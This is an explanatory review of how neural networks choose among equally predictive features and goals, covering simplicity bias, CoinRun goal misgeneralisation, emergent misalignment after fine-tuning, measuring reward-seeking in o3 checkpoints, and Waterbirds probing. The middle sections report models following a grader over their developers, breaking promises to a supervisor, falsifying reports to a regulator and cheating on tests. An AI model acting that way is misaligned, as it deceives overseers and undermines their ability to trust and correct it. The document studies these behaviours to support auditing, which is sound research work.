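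Suppose that three rules compete. In this invented example, a colour rule takes 100 bits to describe and wastes 0.2 bits per example. A shape rule takes 1,000 bits and wastes 0.02, and a rule that uses a complicated watermark takes 11,000 bits and wastes none. Their total costs in bits are:

| Training examples | Colour | Shape | Watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 300 | 1,020 | 11,000 |
| 5,000 | 1,100 | 1,100 | 11,000 |
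| 50,000 | 10,100 | 2,000 | 11,000 |
| 500,000 | 100,100 | 11,000 | 11,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 200,100 | 21,000 | 11,000 |

Shape takes 900 more bits to describe than colour but saves 0.18 bits per example, so it gives a shorter total description after 900/0.18 = 5,000 examples. The watermark takes another 10,000 bits to describe and saves a further 0.02 bits per example, so it gives the shortest total after 10,000/0.02 = 500,000 examples.

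Marty and colleagues tested the theory on small fully connected networks that had to classify handwritten digits as below 5 or not. They coloured low digits green and high digits red in one group of images, and reversed the colours in the other.

In the first experiment, the reversed group contained a quarter of the images, so colour alone gave the right label 75% of the time, while the digit's shape always did. A rule with 75% accuracy leaves about 0.81 bits of uncertainty per label. This adds up as the dataset grows, so the theory predicts that the network will use colour only while the dataset is small.

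In the second experiment, the groups were equal in size, which made colour useless on its own. The researchers also flipped 15% of the labels before choosing the colours, which limited shape to 85% accuracy. Each image had a watermark along its right edge, one of 50 patterns used only for its group. A network that had memorised all 100 patterns could identify the group and then read the label from the colour without error.

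To predict when networks would switch, the researchers needed each rule's description length. They trained networks on larger and larger samples in which only one feature was informative. They then added up how much worse each of these networks predicted the next labels than the final network did:

L(p_N) ≈ Σᵢ [ log p_N(yᵢ | xᵢ) − log pᵢ(yᵢ | xᵢ) ]

Here pᵢ is the network trained on the examples before example i, and p_N is the final network. By this measure, a feature is simple if a network can learn it from few examples. The theory therefore predicts which of several competing features a network will use from how quickly networks learn each one alone. This is a real prediction, but it is less fundamental than the term "description length" suggests, because the measured length depends on the network and the training procedure as well as the feature.

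The predicted and observed dataset sizes at the switch had a correlation of 0.976 across different levels of noise and numbers of watermarks. Networks switched from colour at smaller dataset sizes when colour was less reliable, and from shape at larger dataset sizes when there were more watermarks. Marty and colleagues did not test convolutional networks or transformers, because estimating the costs requires training many networks from scratch.

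Unlike ideal compressors, the networks switched gradually from one feature to the other. The theory predicts a sudden switch because it allows only rules that use separate features. At dataset sizes near the switch, the networks had learned both features, and the less influential one still affected their output.

In the second experiment, networks relied on shape most at intermediate dataset sizes. With more data they turned to the watermarks, which are less dependable because they would stop working on new images with unfamiliar patterns. Marty and colleagues also suggest that pretraining can supply part of a complex feature's description in advance, leaving less to learn. This fits Lim and colleagues' finding that a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet relied less on the brightness shortcut when classifying dogs and cats.

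### When two features are equally predictive

The cost formula shows why this theory always favours the simpler of two equally predictive features. If two rules waste the same number of bits, e, on each example, the difference between their total costs is:

[L(p₁) + N·e] − [L(p₂) + N·e] = L(p₁) − L(p₂)

For the diagonal sprites, e is zero for every cue, so the number of examples cancels out. The theory therefore predicts that even a million more sprites of the same kind would not make a network switch from colour to shape. The correlation of 0.976 cannot confirm this prediction, because it compares the points at which networks did switch.

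The sprite results mostly agree with the theory, since every architecture relied mainly on colour. ResNet-20's slight reliance on scale and shape does not fit, because an ideal compressor would use colour alone. The theory also allows the simpler feature to differ between networks, because a feature's complexity depends on the training procedure. A bright pixel could be simpler than the digit under one optimiser and more complex under another.

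A few exceptions would change the prediction. If the colour rule in the invented example were wrong on one image in a thousand and the shape rule were always right, the colour rule would need about 0.011 extra bits per example. The shape rule would give the shorter total description after about 79,000 examples, of which only about 79 would contradict colour. Real networks can need far more exceptions. Those trained on noisy linear data kept using the linear feature despite thousands of ambiguous examples.

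An ideal compressor would leave out the losing rule, because storing a second, redundant rule would lengthen the description without saving any bits on the labels. Gradient descent does not have to produce such a compact network, and Marty and colleagues measured only outputs, so their networks could still have contained a rule that had no effect on the output. Their results do show that two versions of a network with the same architecture and the same kind of data may rely on different features if one was trained on more examples, so an auditor should not assume that both use the same feature.

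## Agents and language models: which of several sufficient goals training selects

The networks in the previous cases only labelled inputs. Other networks choose actions, and their training can leave open which goal those actions serve. A system's "goal" here means only the outcome its behaviour keeps bringing about in different situations, whether or not the system contains an explicit statement of it. In reinforcement learning, a network acts in an environment and receives a numerical reward, and training makes the actions that earned more reward more likely. Two goals are redundant if pursuing either one would earn the same reward throughout training.

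### CoinRun: reaching the coin or going right

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on CoinRun, a simple video game. The player starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin, which is the only source of reward. During training the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall, so going right earned as much reward as seeking the coin. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the trained agent generally ran past it to the end of the level. The agent could still get through levels but did not pursue the intended goal, a failure the researchers call goal misgeneralisation.

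An agent that ignores the coin still bumps into it fairly often, so success rates need a baseline. A follow-up study, *CoinRun* (2023), trained a standard agent on 100,000 levels and tested it on 50,000 others with the coin moved. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, 3.63 percentage points above the baseline. Even that small advantage may come from its skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

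Langosco and colleagues found that agents sought the coin far more reliably when just 2% of the training levels had it in a random place. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of each level was also enough for agents to find coins anywhere. In a maze game where the cheese always lay in the top right corner, however, the agent learned to go to the corner, and it kept doing so until the cheese could appear in quite a large region around it.

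The networks trained on noisy linear data could memorise the examples whose labels their preferred feature did not determine. Memorising is harder in a game that generates many different levels, which may be why even a few exceptions made a difference in CoinRun.

Langosco and colleagues also tested whether an agent would follow colour or shape. They trained it to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials. This matches the preference for colour in the Trifeature and sprite experiments, although one pair of objects cannot show that agents prefer colour in general.

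### What happened to the coin as a goal

The CoinRun agent had an actor that chose the moves and a critic that estimated future reward to guide the actor's training. Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's estimates for 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level, but the coin made no discernible difference.

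The actor and critic also learned different proxies: the actor learned to go right, and the critic learned to value the wall. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the critic gave its highest estimates just before the wall, but the actor continued through it in all 114 trials. An auditor who inferred the goal from the critic would therefore have predicted the wrong behaviour, even though the two were trained together on the same rewards.

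These tests measure only outputs, so they can't show whether the coin goal was unlearned, unread or masked. Masking is possible because the way to the right was open in every level. If the agent had a coin-seeking mechanism that took over only when it could not go right, moving the coin would not reveal it. The 2% result doesn't show that the original agent had a hidden coin goal either, because the agents in that experiment were trained on different levels from the start.

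### Narrow and general solutions in fine-tuned language models

Fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset, can leave the same kind of ambiguity. A model fine-tuned only on harmful medical advice could fit the data by giving harmful advice only about medicine, or by becoming harmful in general. Both solutions produce the training answers and differ only on questions outside medicine.

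Models often learn the general solution, an effect called emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when models fine-tuned on insecure code misbehaved in unrelated conversations, as *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* recounts. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts in a pre-registered survey failed to predict the effect.

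To find out why, they needed a narrow solution for comparison. An earlier write-up of the work, *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, describes how they obtained one by penalising changes in the model's behaviour in other domains:

L = L_advice + λ · D(tuned model, original model)

The first term rewards the model for reproducing the bad advice. D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. Here it compares the models' outputs on prompts from other domains, and the constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. The resulting models gave bad medical advice but did not give misaligned answers to general questions. The penalty supplied information that the medical data lacked, much as a blue triangle does for a network trained on red triangles.

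The researchers found narrow solutions of three sizes. The smallest was a *steering vector*, a fixed list of numbers added to the model's activations. The other two were low-rank adapters, which add a restricted change to a weight matrix. A rank-1 adapter changes W to W + baᵀ, where a and b are vectors, so for an input x it adds b multiplied by the number a·x to the output. That number can act as a gate if it is large for medical text and close to zero elsewhere. A rank-32 adapter adds 32 such terms. A steering vector is the same for every prompt, so it has no gate and can be narrow only if later layers respond to it differently in different contexts.

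Soligo and colleagues conclude that the general solution is "measurably more stable and more efficient" than the narrow one. A solution is more efficient if it reaches a lower loss for a given size of change to the model, and more stable if perturbing that change raises the loss less. The general solution did better on both measures even on the narrow task. This seems odd at first, because behaving normally outside medicine should not raise the loss on medical questions.

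A reader's comment on *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* offers the explanation that the narrow solution has to recognise medical questions and incurs a high loss whenever it fails to. As an invented example, suppose both solutions usually give the next word of the bad advice a probability of 0.5, for a loss of 0.69. If the narrow solution misses 2% of the medical questions and gives the right word there a probability of only 0.001, its average loss rises to 0.82. The general solution avoids this extra loss because it doesn't have to recognise medical questions.

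This fits a preference for simple features, because an unconditional change is simpler than a conditional one. Availability may also matter. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* summarises other studies that found evidence that fine-tuned models adopt a misaligned persona. One of these studies identified an internal "evil persona" feature that was strongly active in such models. If the original model already had this feature, fine-tuning would only have to strengthen it.

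However, this comparison uses only the narrow solution that training found under this particular penalty, and a better one may exist. The narrow solution was also trained separately, so it shows that the same model could have learned the narrow behaviour, but not that a generally misaligned model contains that behaviour as a dormant alternative.

It is also unclear what counts as "unconditional", because a single disposition can produce conditional behaviour, as another comment on the same post points out. A model disposed to do whatever training rewards might cheat on hard problems and behave well on easy ones, without a separate rule for each.

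### Following the grader or following the developer

Developers now train language models by reinforcement learning on large collections of tasks, with an automated *grader* to score each answer. A model that does what its developers intend and one that does what the grader rewards behave identically as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) devised a way to distinguish the two. They define reward-seeking as how much a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards, so measuring it required changing those beliefs.

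Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would be simpler, but a model may disbelieve the statement or recognise it as a test. Højmark and colleagues instead fine-tuned models on invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks, that treated the preference as an established fact. One copy of the model learned that the grader rewards a certain coding style while another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, wants the opposite. A second copy learned the reverse. A companion post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, gives the measure:

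grader gap = rate_f(G_f, D_¬f) − rate_f(G_¬f, D_f)

Here f is the style, and rate_f is how often the model uses it instead of the alternative. G_f means that the grader prefers f, and D_¬f means that the other authority prefers the alternative. A model that always follows the grader scores +1, and one that always follows the other authority scores −1. A model that uses f regardless of who prefers it scores 0. Two copies are necessary because, with only one, a habit of using f would look like obedience to the grader.

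The researchers applied this to several checkpoints, or saved copies, from a single reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3 model. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap in favour of the grader grew from the early checkpoints to the late ones, although the strength of the trend varied between evaluations. The gap changed comparatively little when neither authority was the grader, so training had not simply made the model more responsive to authorities in general.

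A second test measured honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but then could not finish its task without that tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Documents: grader rewards finishing the task | Documents: grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The gaps are more informative than the individual rates. On the early checkpoint, both sets of documents lowered the rate of broken promises substantially, probably because both made honesty more prominent. On the late checkpoint, documents stating that the grader rewards finishing the task changed the rate little. Højmark and colleagues found the same pattern in a test where the model faced negative consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator.

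They also checked the method on models whose aims they knew. They trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, to favour the user, the grader and OpenAI's leadership respectively. On short programming tasks, each copy's gaps correctly indicated which authority it had been trained to favour. Another version of that model, which Redwood Research had trained to cheat on tests, had an average grader gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The gap changed far less in a weaker cheater based on Kimi K2.5.

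The result may not hold for every model trained this way. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 4 December 2026) reports an attempt to repeat the study on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after this kind of reinforcement learning, in which the effect did not appear. The o3 trend comes from one run, and the two models differ in too many ways to say which difference explains the conflicting results.

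A large grader gap also leaves the model's goal partly undetermined. The model might follow the grader to get reward or to protect some other objective from being trained away, and the method does not distinguish these. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several motivations close to reward-seeking are at least as plausible as reward-seeking itself. They would produce the same behaviour during training but could lead to different behaviour later, so finding that a model learned to follow the grader rather than the developer may still leave open which motivation it learned.

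The late checkpoint could still act honestly, since it broke only 9% of its promises when the documents said that the grader rewards honesty. Its written reasoning sometimes mentioned the conflict with what its developers wanted, so it also represented their preference without acting on it, but the documents had just taught it that preference. These results don't show that the model also had the losing goal, serving the developers, as a separate goal that could take over, and the experiment did not look for one in the activations.

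Detecting a model's awareness of a grader from its activations is also not enough to show that the grader determined its answer. Højmark and colleagues note that Anthropic's activation monitor detected such awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8.

### Why varied training may favour general strategies

Following a grader can be useful on thousands of tasks, while a trick learned for one task may be useful only there. This could offset a preference for simple features, which would seem to favour the trick because working out what a grader would check is harder to learn.

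Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) presents Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. It predicts that, with total compute held fixed, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

An invented example shows how this could happen. A model can earn reward in each environment by a local trick or a general strategy, and at the start it uses the trick 100 times as often. The odds of using either one double with every ten batches of training on which that one earns reward, and training lasts 200 batches.

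| Environments | Growth of each trick | Growth of the general strategy | More common at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 1,000,000-fold | about 1,000,000-fold | Trick, by 100 to 1 |
| 2 | about 1,000-fold | about 1,000,000-fold | General strategy, by about 10 to 1 |
| 10 | 4-fold | about 1,000,000-fold | General strategy, by about 2,600 to 1 |

With more environments, each trick gets fewer batches, while every batch still strengthens the general strategy. This depends on the assumption that practice in one environment carries over fully to the others, without which the general strategy would have no advantage.

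*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model. The less likely reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied the training has to be before it dominates. With both quantities on logarithmic scales, the boundary between the cases where it dominates and those where it doesn't is roughly a straight line. Description length offers another explanation. If each trick takes 100 bits to describe and the general strategy takes 1,000, the general strategy is shorter for any model that would otherwise need more than ten tricks. The strategy that is useful in many settings is then also the simpler one, but only when description length is counted over the whole collection of tasks.

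Reward-seeking is not the only behaviour that works across many environments, however. A reader of *Physics of RL* objected that arithmetic does too. So does doing what the developers intend, provided that the graders reward it. But on tasks where the grader and the developer disagree, the grader's judgement predicts the reward perfectly, by definition, and the developer's intention does not. Højmark and colleagues argue that training on such tasks pushes directly against the intended behaviour. Flawed graders would then favour reward-seeking in the same way that randomly placed coins favoured seeking the coin, because in both cases the competing goal fails on some of the training examples.

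This also explains why variety helped in CoinRun and could hurt here. CoinRun's levels already varied in their obstacles and enemies, but going right worked in all of them. Varying the coin's position helped because going right then no longer always led to the coin. Adding more tasks to a language model's training will not expose reward-seeking if following the grader earns full reward on all of them.

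### Starting prevalence and traits that hitchhike

A strategy's starting frequency matters for another reason. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a behaviour's gain in a batch of reinforcement learning depends on how common it already is:

Δθ = κη · π · Ā

Δθ is the increase in the behaviour's log-weight, κη is a constant of the training recipe, π is the share of attempts that show the behaviour, and Ā is its average advantage over the other attempts. If two behaviours have the same advantage but one appears in 20% of attempts and the other in 2%, the log-weight of the first increases ten times as much. In the report, prevalence and advantage measured before reinforcement learning predicted how behaviours would change more accurately than prevalence alone.

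The advantage also shrinks as the model improves. GRPO, the method the report describes, scores each attempt relative to others on the same prompt. If a share p of the attempts succeed, the standardised advantage of a success is √((1 − p)/p), which is 1 when half succeed and about 0.1 when 99% do. Once a common strategy is earning the reward, a rare one that works equally well therefore receives less and less reinforcement. This resembles gradient starvation, except that the learning signal shrinks because the model often succeeds, not because it is confident.

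Training can also spread traits that nobody rewarded. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that the change in a trait's average level T over one training step follows the Price equation from evolutionary biology:

ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω · Δs]

Here s is how strongly an answer shows the trait, and ω is the factor by which training changes its probability. The first term is positive if the answers that become more likely tend to show the trait. The second term accounts for changes in a given answer's trait score, which can happen only if the score depends on the model's internals.

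They tested the equation on a small language model that received arithmetic questions and a hint about each answer. The hint was right between 10% and 90% of the time, depending on the run, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. The equation's estimates closely tracked how strongly wrong hints came to influence the model. However, calculating ω requires the model's probabilities after the training step, so the equation accounts for a change that has already happened, whereas the Beam formula is meant to forecast one.

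If going right and reaching the coin coincide in every training episode, the two traits have the same scores. The equation's first term is then identical for both, so selection among episodes cannot favour either goal. Any difference in which goal the agent learns has to come from how each weight update changes its behaviour in levels it has not played, which depends on the architecture, the optimiser and what the network already computes.

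Selection can neither strengthen nor remove a goal that makes no difference to any output. The goal's internal traces may still strengthen or fade through the second term, as the weights change for other reasons. This is difficult to measure because a model may represent the same trait in a different direction after an update. Soubki and colleagues avoided the problem in their test of internal traits by training only the layers above the one they measured. In an ordinary run every layer can change, so an auditor checking whether a losing goal has survived may have to fit a new probe at each checkpoint and then show that all the probes detect the same thing.

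## Waterbirds: a feature that is represented but not used

Researchers have found an unused feature almost intact in image networks, where a new probe is easy to fit and check. The best-known case is Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs. Each image combines a bird from one photo collection with a land or water background from another, and the network must classify the bird as a landbird or a waterbird. Of the 4,795 training images, 4,555 show a bird on the matching background and 240 do not, so the background alone gives the right answer for 95% of them.

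A network that used only the background would score about 95% on similar data and fail on every mismatched image. Researchers therefore divide the test images into four groups, one for each combination of bird and background, and report accuracy on the worst group.

### Retraining only the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds, starting from weights pretrained on ImageNet. The last layer of such a network computes its answer as a weighted sum:

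f(x) = w·e(x) + b

Here e(x) is the list of 2,048 activations that the earlier layers produce for image x. The researchers froze those layers, discarded w and b, and fitted new values by logistic regression on images from the validation set. They used every image in the smallest group and drew the same number at random from each of the other groups, so the background no longer predicted the bird. They repeated the sampling and fitting ten times and averaged the weights.

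Accuracy on the worst group rose from 74.9% to 92.9%. Average accuracy, weighted to match the training data, fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. Group DRO, which uses group labels to train the whole network to do well on its worst group, reached a slightly lower worst-group accuracy of 91.4%.

The frozen layers produced the same activations before and after the last layer was retrained, and the new layer could only weight them differently. The network must therefore already have represented the birds in a way that let a weighted sum of activations distinguish them. The balanced sample was too small to teach an untrained network to do this. When the researchers retrained every layer from scratch on balanced validation data, accuracy on the worst group was only 35.6%.

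This shows that the network learned the feature, but calling it "unread" is not quite right. Kirichenko and colleagues also ran the equivalent of the grey-triangle test, placing the birds on a plain grey background without changing the network's weights.

| Training images | Worst group, land and water backgrounds | Worst group, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches bird in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
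| Background matches bird in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches bird in 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

In the third row, bird and background were perfectly redundant during training, yet the original last layer classified birds on grey backgrounds almost as well as a network trained only on such images. By the earlier definition, the bird feature was masked. The last layer already gave it some weight, but too little to reliably override a conflicting background.

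The network's raw outputs support this. Kirichenko and colleagues found that the output for a complete image was close to the sum of the outputs for the bird alone and the background alone. As an invented example, suppose the bird contributes +2 or −2 and the background +3 or −3. A matching image gets 5 in the right direction, a mismatched one gets 1 in the wrong direction, and a bird on a grey background gets 2 in the right direction. Doubling the weight on the bird corrects the mismatched image. *Complexity Matters* (2024) likewise attributes the benefit of last-layer retraining to lowering the weights on units for the misleading feature relative to those on units for the wanted one.

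When the cues were perfectly redundant, the networks did not clearly favor the background over the bird. The researchers also trained networks to name the background, with the bird as the misleading cue, and accuracy on the worst group was 36.1%. If every bird matches its background in training, the two tasks have the same images and labels, so the worst-group scores from both tasks should describe the same kind of network. That network followed the bird in 38.4% of images in one mismatched group and in 63.9% in the other, where it followed the background in the remaining 36.1%. If the separate training runs produced similar networks, they followed the bird in about half of the images where the cues conflicted.

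### What ImageNet had already taught the network

These results seem to contradict the slab and stacked-image experiments, in which networks used only the simplest feature. One reason is that the Waterbirds networks did not start from random weights. Kirichenko and colleagues repeated the procedure with different starting weights on both Waterbirds and the CelebA blond-hair task. The table shows accuracy on the worst group before and after they retrained the last layer.

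| Training of the frozen layers | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, then the task | 74.9% → 92.9% | 46.9% → 88.3% |
| The task only | 6.9% → 53.9% | 39.8% → 85.0% |
| ImageNet only | 88.7% | 73.1% |

Without ImageNet pretraining, the Waterbirds network barely learned to recognise birds, and training a new last layer helped little. A new last layer did far better on top of pretrained layers that had never been trained on Waterbirds. The experiment therefore mainly shows that further training did not destroy a bird feature the network already had. CelebA is better evidence that a network can learn such a feature during the task, since a new last layer reached 85.0% on top of layers trained only on CelebA. CelebA also has far more training images.

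Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, tested many more pretrained networks. One was a large ConvNeXt pretrained on ImageNet-22k, which includes many of the kinds of bird in Waterbirds. Retraining its last layer gave 94% accuracy on the worst group when the other layers had not been trained on Waterbirds and 94.3% when they had. They advise against using Waterbirds as a main measure of feature learning.

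### The effect of a few exceptions

Pretraining cannot fully explain why the features are recoverable, because Kirichenko and colleagues also found recoverable features in networks trained from random weights. In one experiment, a small convolutional network sorted handwritten digits into five classes, each usually with its own colour.

| Colour matches class in training | Worst group, original network | Worst group, new last layer |
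|---|---|---|
| 80% | 85.1% | 93.8% |
| 90% | 66.0% | 92.6% |
| 95% | 40.8% | 91.6% |
| 99.5% | 0% | 80.4% |
| 100% | 0% | 77.3% |

The original network could score 0% and still contain a good deal of information about the digit. But some of the 77.3% in the last row may not be due to training, since random weights also preserve information about shape.

A second experiment included a control for this kind of problem. The researchers stacked a handwritten zero or one on top of a harder image (another digit, an item of clothing or a CIFAR-10 photograph). They trained one network on the stacked images and a control network on the top digits alone, then refitted the last layer of each to classify the harder image. The control networks reached 92.5% for digits, 92.1% for clothing and 61.4% for photographs, although they had not been trained on those images before the refit.

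When the two halves were perfectly redundant, the networks trained on stacked images clearly beat the control only on digits, about 99% to 92%. On clothing and photographs, they did about as well as the control, which had no chance to learn the feature. Without that comparison, the clothing result would look like evidence of a learned feature. When the top digit was wrong in 1% or 5% of training images, the networks beat the control on all three kinds of image.

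*Freeze then Train* (2022) gives a theoretical reason. In its analysis, ordinary training learns the wanted features well only if they have much less noise than the misleading ones. A feature's noise is the part of the label it cannot account for, so examples where the misleading feature disagrees with the label add to its noise. When both features predict the label perfectly, neither has any noise, and the condition does not hold.

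The remaining disagreement is partly about what to measure. Shah and colleagues measured what determined the network's output, which may not show what a new last layer could recover. Hermann and Lampinen measured whether training made a cue easier or harder to decode than it was in the untrained network. Kirichenko and colleagues tested whether enough of the feature remained to classify well, which can be true even if training made the feature harder to decode.

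The cue that causes the errors also does not always become easier to decode during training. Gender was the misleading cue in the CelebA networks that Izmailov and colleagues trained, but in many of them it became harder to decode.

### What a new last layer cannot recover

Du (2023), in *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks*, objects that retraining the last layer does not fully measure a network's ability to use the wanted features. Du paired the digit 1 with photographs of automobiles and cats, and the digit 2 with photographs of dogs and trucks. The label was the object in the photograph, so the photograph was sufficient to predict it, while the digit only narrowed the four possible labels to two.

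The trained ResNet-18 used the digit and the photograph in sequence. When the digit was 1, it answered "automobile" or "cat" 99.73% of the time and classified 99% of dogs as cats. On test images that combined digits and photographs freely, its accuracy was 49.24%. Yet it distinguished vehicles from animals 96.83% of the time without retraining.

A new last layer raised accuracy to 68.12%, compared with 87.75% for a network trained on the photographs alone. Du suggests that the intermediate layers had lost some of the information. The errors fit this explanation. The retrained network still distinguished vehicles from animals 97.55% of the time, but when it got the category right, it chose the correct class only about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. During training, the network could always use the digit to tell cats from dogs, and it needed the photograph only to tell cats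 from automobiles.

"The photograph" is therefore too coarse a description of the losing feature. The network learned the distinction that the digit left undecided well, but it learned the one between cats and dogs, which the digit already settled, poorly. Du refitted only the last layer, however, so an earlier layer may still have distinguished cats from dogs.

A similar limit appears in networks trained on ImageNet. Kirichenko and colleagues tested a standard ResNet-50 on images with the shape of one object and the texture of another, and it classified 21.4% of them by shape. Retraining its last layer on images with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, while training a whole network on those images gave 81.4%.

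### Important features with little variance

Even a feature that a network uses perfectly well can be hard to find. The network with one easy and one hard output, described earlier, comes from the experiments in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*. The easy feature was a single input bit, and the hard one was whether four other bits had an odd or even sum. Lampinen and colleagues measured how much of the variation in the activations each feature explained:

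share = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h‖²

Here h is the activation vector with its average subtracted, and ĥ is the best linear prediction of h from the feature's value. The shares of variance given earlier were over 50% for the easy feature and about 5% for the hard one. Since variance grows with the square of distance, the average activations for the hard feature's two values were about a third as far apart as those for the easy feature's. The last layer can make up for this smaller distance with larger weights.

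The gap reflects both the order of learning and the greater number of ways to compute a hard feature, which can spread the feature's variance over several patterns of activation. When the researchers trained the hard feature first and counted every pattern of its four input bits, the gap disappeared. Other influences on variance had little to do with difficulty. A feature present in 10% of examples took up less variance than an equally difficult one present in 50%. In residual networks trained to identify colour, shape and texture, shape took up the most variance, even though the networks learned it most slowly.

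A common way to simplify activations is to keep only their *principal components*, the directions in which they vary most. With the top two components, the network's accuracy was still perfect on the easy feature, but it stayed at chance on the hard one until the researchers kept at least four.

Lampinen and colleagues also moved the activations along the direction for each feature. This reversed the network's answer about that feature without changing its answer about the other. The hard feature needed a smaller shift, so it mattered to the output despite its small share of the variance.

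The same concern applies to sparse autoencoders, which researchers train to rebuild a network's activations from a few active components at a time. A component that explains little variance contributes little to the reconstruction error, so the autoencoder may not learn it. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) examined a sparse autoencoder for a language model that had to identify the right name. All the components together explained 99.7% of the variance, the fifteen interpreted as carrying information about names explained 30.7%, and the most selective of those fifteen explained only 3.4%.

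Some recent audit methods still measure importance by variance. *ICON decomposition* (2026), a method for finding shortcuts, scores each concept by its share of the variance in a layer's activations. The hard feature in the two-output network would score about a tenth as much as the easy one, although each completely determines one output.

Comparing networks' representations can also mislead. In *Representation biases*, Lampinen and colleagues show that a network computing both features can look very similar to one that computes only the easy feature, and very different from one that computes only the hard feature.

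### How variance affects a probe

Downstream models are also less likely to use a feature with small variance. Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on the activations of networks that had learned both features, using labels that the two features predicted equally well. When both were highly predictive, the classifiers relied much more on the easy one.

Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, explain this preference for linear classifiers. Training usually penalises large weights, and a direction with little variance needs a large weight to have much effect. If λₖ is the variance in direction k and vₖ is the size of that direction's typical contribution to the output, the penalty is proportional to:

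Σₖ vₖ² / λₖ

If one feature has ten times the variance of another, the lower-variance feature incurs ten times the penalty for the same contribution. *Whitening* removes this difference by rescaling the activations so that they vary equally in every direction.

On Waterbirds, whitening the activations raised a probe's accuracy on the worst group by 13.5 percentage points, even though the backgrounds in the probe's training data still predicted the birds. The activations contained the bird information with or without whitening, so the lower score without it reflected how hard that information was for the probe to read. Whitening also helped on CelebA, but made no significant difference on MultiNLI, a language task in which negation words are the misleading cue. Whitening does not always help, because the feature with more variance may be the one the probe should use.

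The choice of data matters at least as much. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) varied the balance of groups in two training sets, one for the original network and one for its new last layer. Retraining gave significant gains only when the second set was better balanced than the first. The study used the standard Waterbirds labels, some of which are known to be wrong. The new layer learns which cue to use from the balanced images, and a network deployed on unfamiliar backgrounds has no such images to learn from.

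### From a probe score to behaviour after a shift

A probe can show that a feature is present and easy to read, but not that the network will use it under a particular shift. The network trained on images in which the bird always matched its background had a worst-group accuracy of 94% when the background was grey and 38.4% when the background could conflict with the bird. The weights were the same in both tests, so no single score for how well they represent birds could have predicted both results.

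Izmailov and colleagues found the same problem when they compared two networks trained on Waterbirds. Worst-group accuracy was 68.8% with ordinary training and 90.6% with group DRO, but with new last layers it was 91.1% and 90.0%. A probe would have detected the bird about equally well in both networks, even though the group DRO network was much better at classifying mismatched images. The networks differed mainly in how their original last layers weighted the features.

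*Representation biases* uses a stricter standard, under which a pattern of activity represents something only if researchers can reliably decode that thing from the pattern and changing the pattern alters behaviour in the expected way. The Waterbirds network comes close to meeting this standard for birds, since the bird determines the answer once the background is removed. But when the background contradicts the bird, the network can still answer according to the background. To predict which one it will follow, an auditor has to compare how much each feature contributes through the network's own last layer. Running the network on the bird alone and the background alone gives a good estimate on Waterbirds, because the two contributions are nearly additive. The same calculation could fail where one mechanism suppresses another.

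## Bracket sequences: an old rule that takes over on new inputs

In Waterbirds, the bird and the background each predicted nearly every label, so networks unsurprisingly used both. More surprisingly, some of the small transformers that Li and colleagues trained on strings of brackets classified their training data almost perfectly, but on new strings followed a rule that would have misclassified a quarter of that data.

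### Two rules for the same strings

Each input is a string of up to 40 opening and closing brackets, which the network must label true or false. Let o(j) and c(j) be the numbers of opening and closing brackets among the first j symbols of a string of length n. Two rules fit the training data:

- counting rule: true if o(n) = c(n)
- nesting rule: true if o(n) = c(n) and o(j) ≥ c(j) at every position j

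Both rules accept `(())` and reject `()))`. The counting rule accepts `())(` because it has two brackets of each kind, but the nesting rule rejects it because the third symbol has no open bracket to close. Li and colleagues left all strings on which the rules differ out of the training data and used 1,000 of them as the test of new inputs. A network's *nesting score* is the share of these test strings that it rejects, which is 0% under the counting rule and 100% under the nesting rule.

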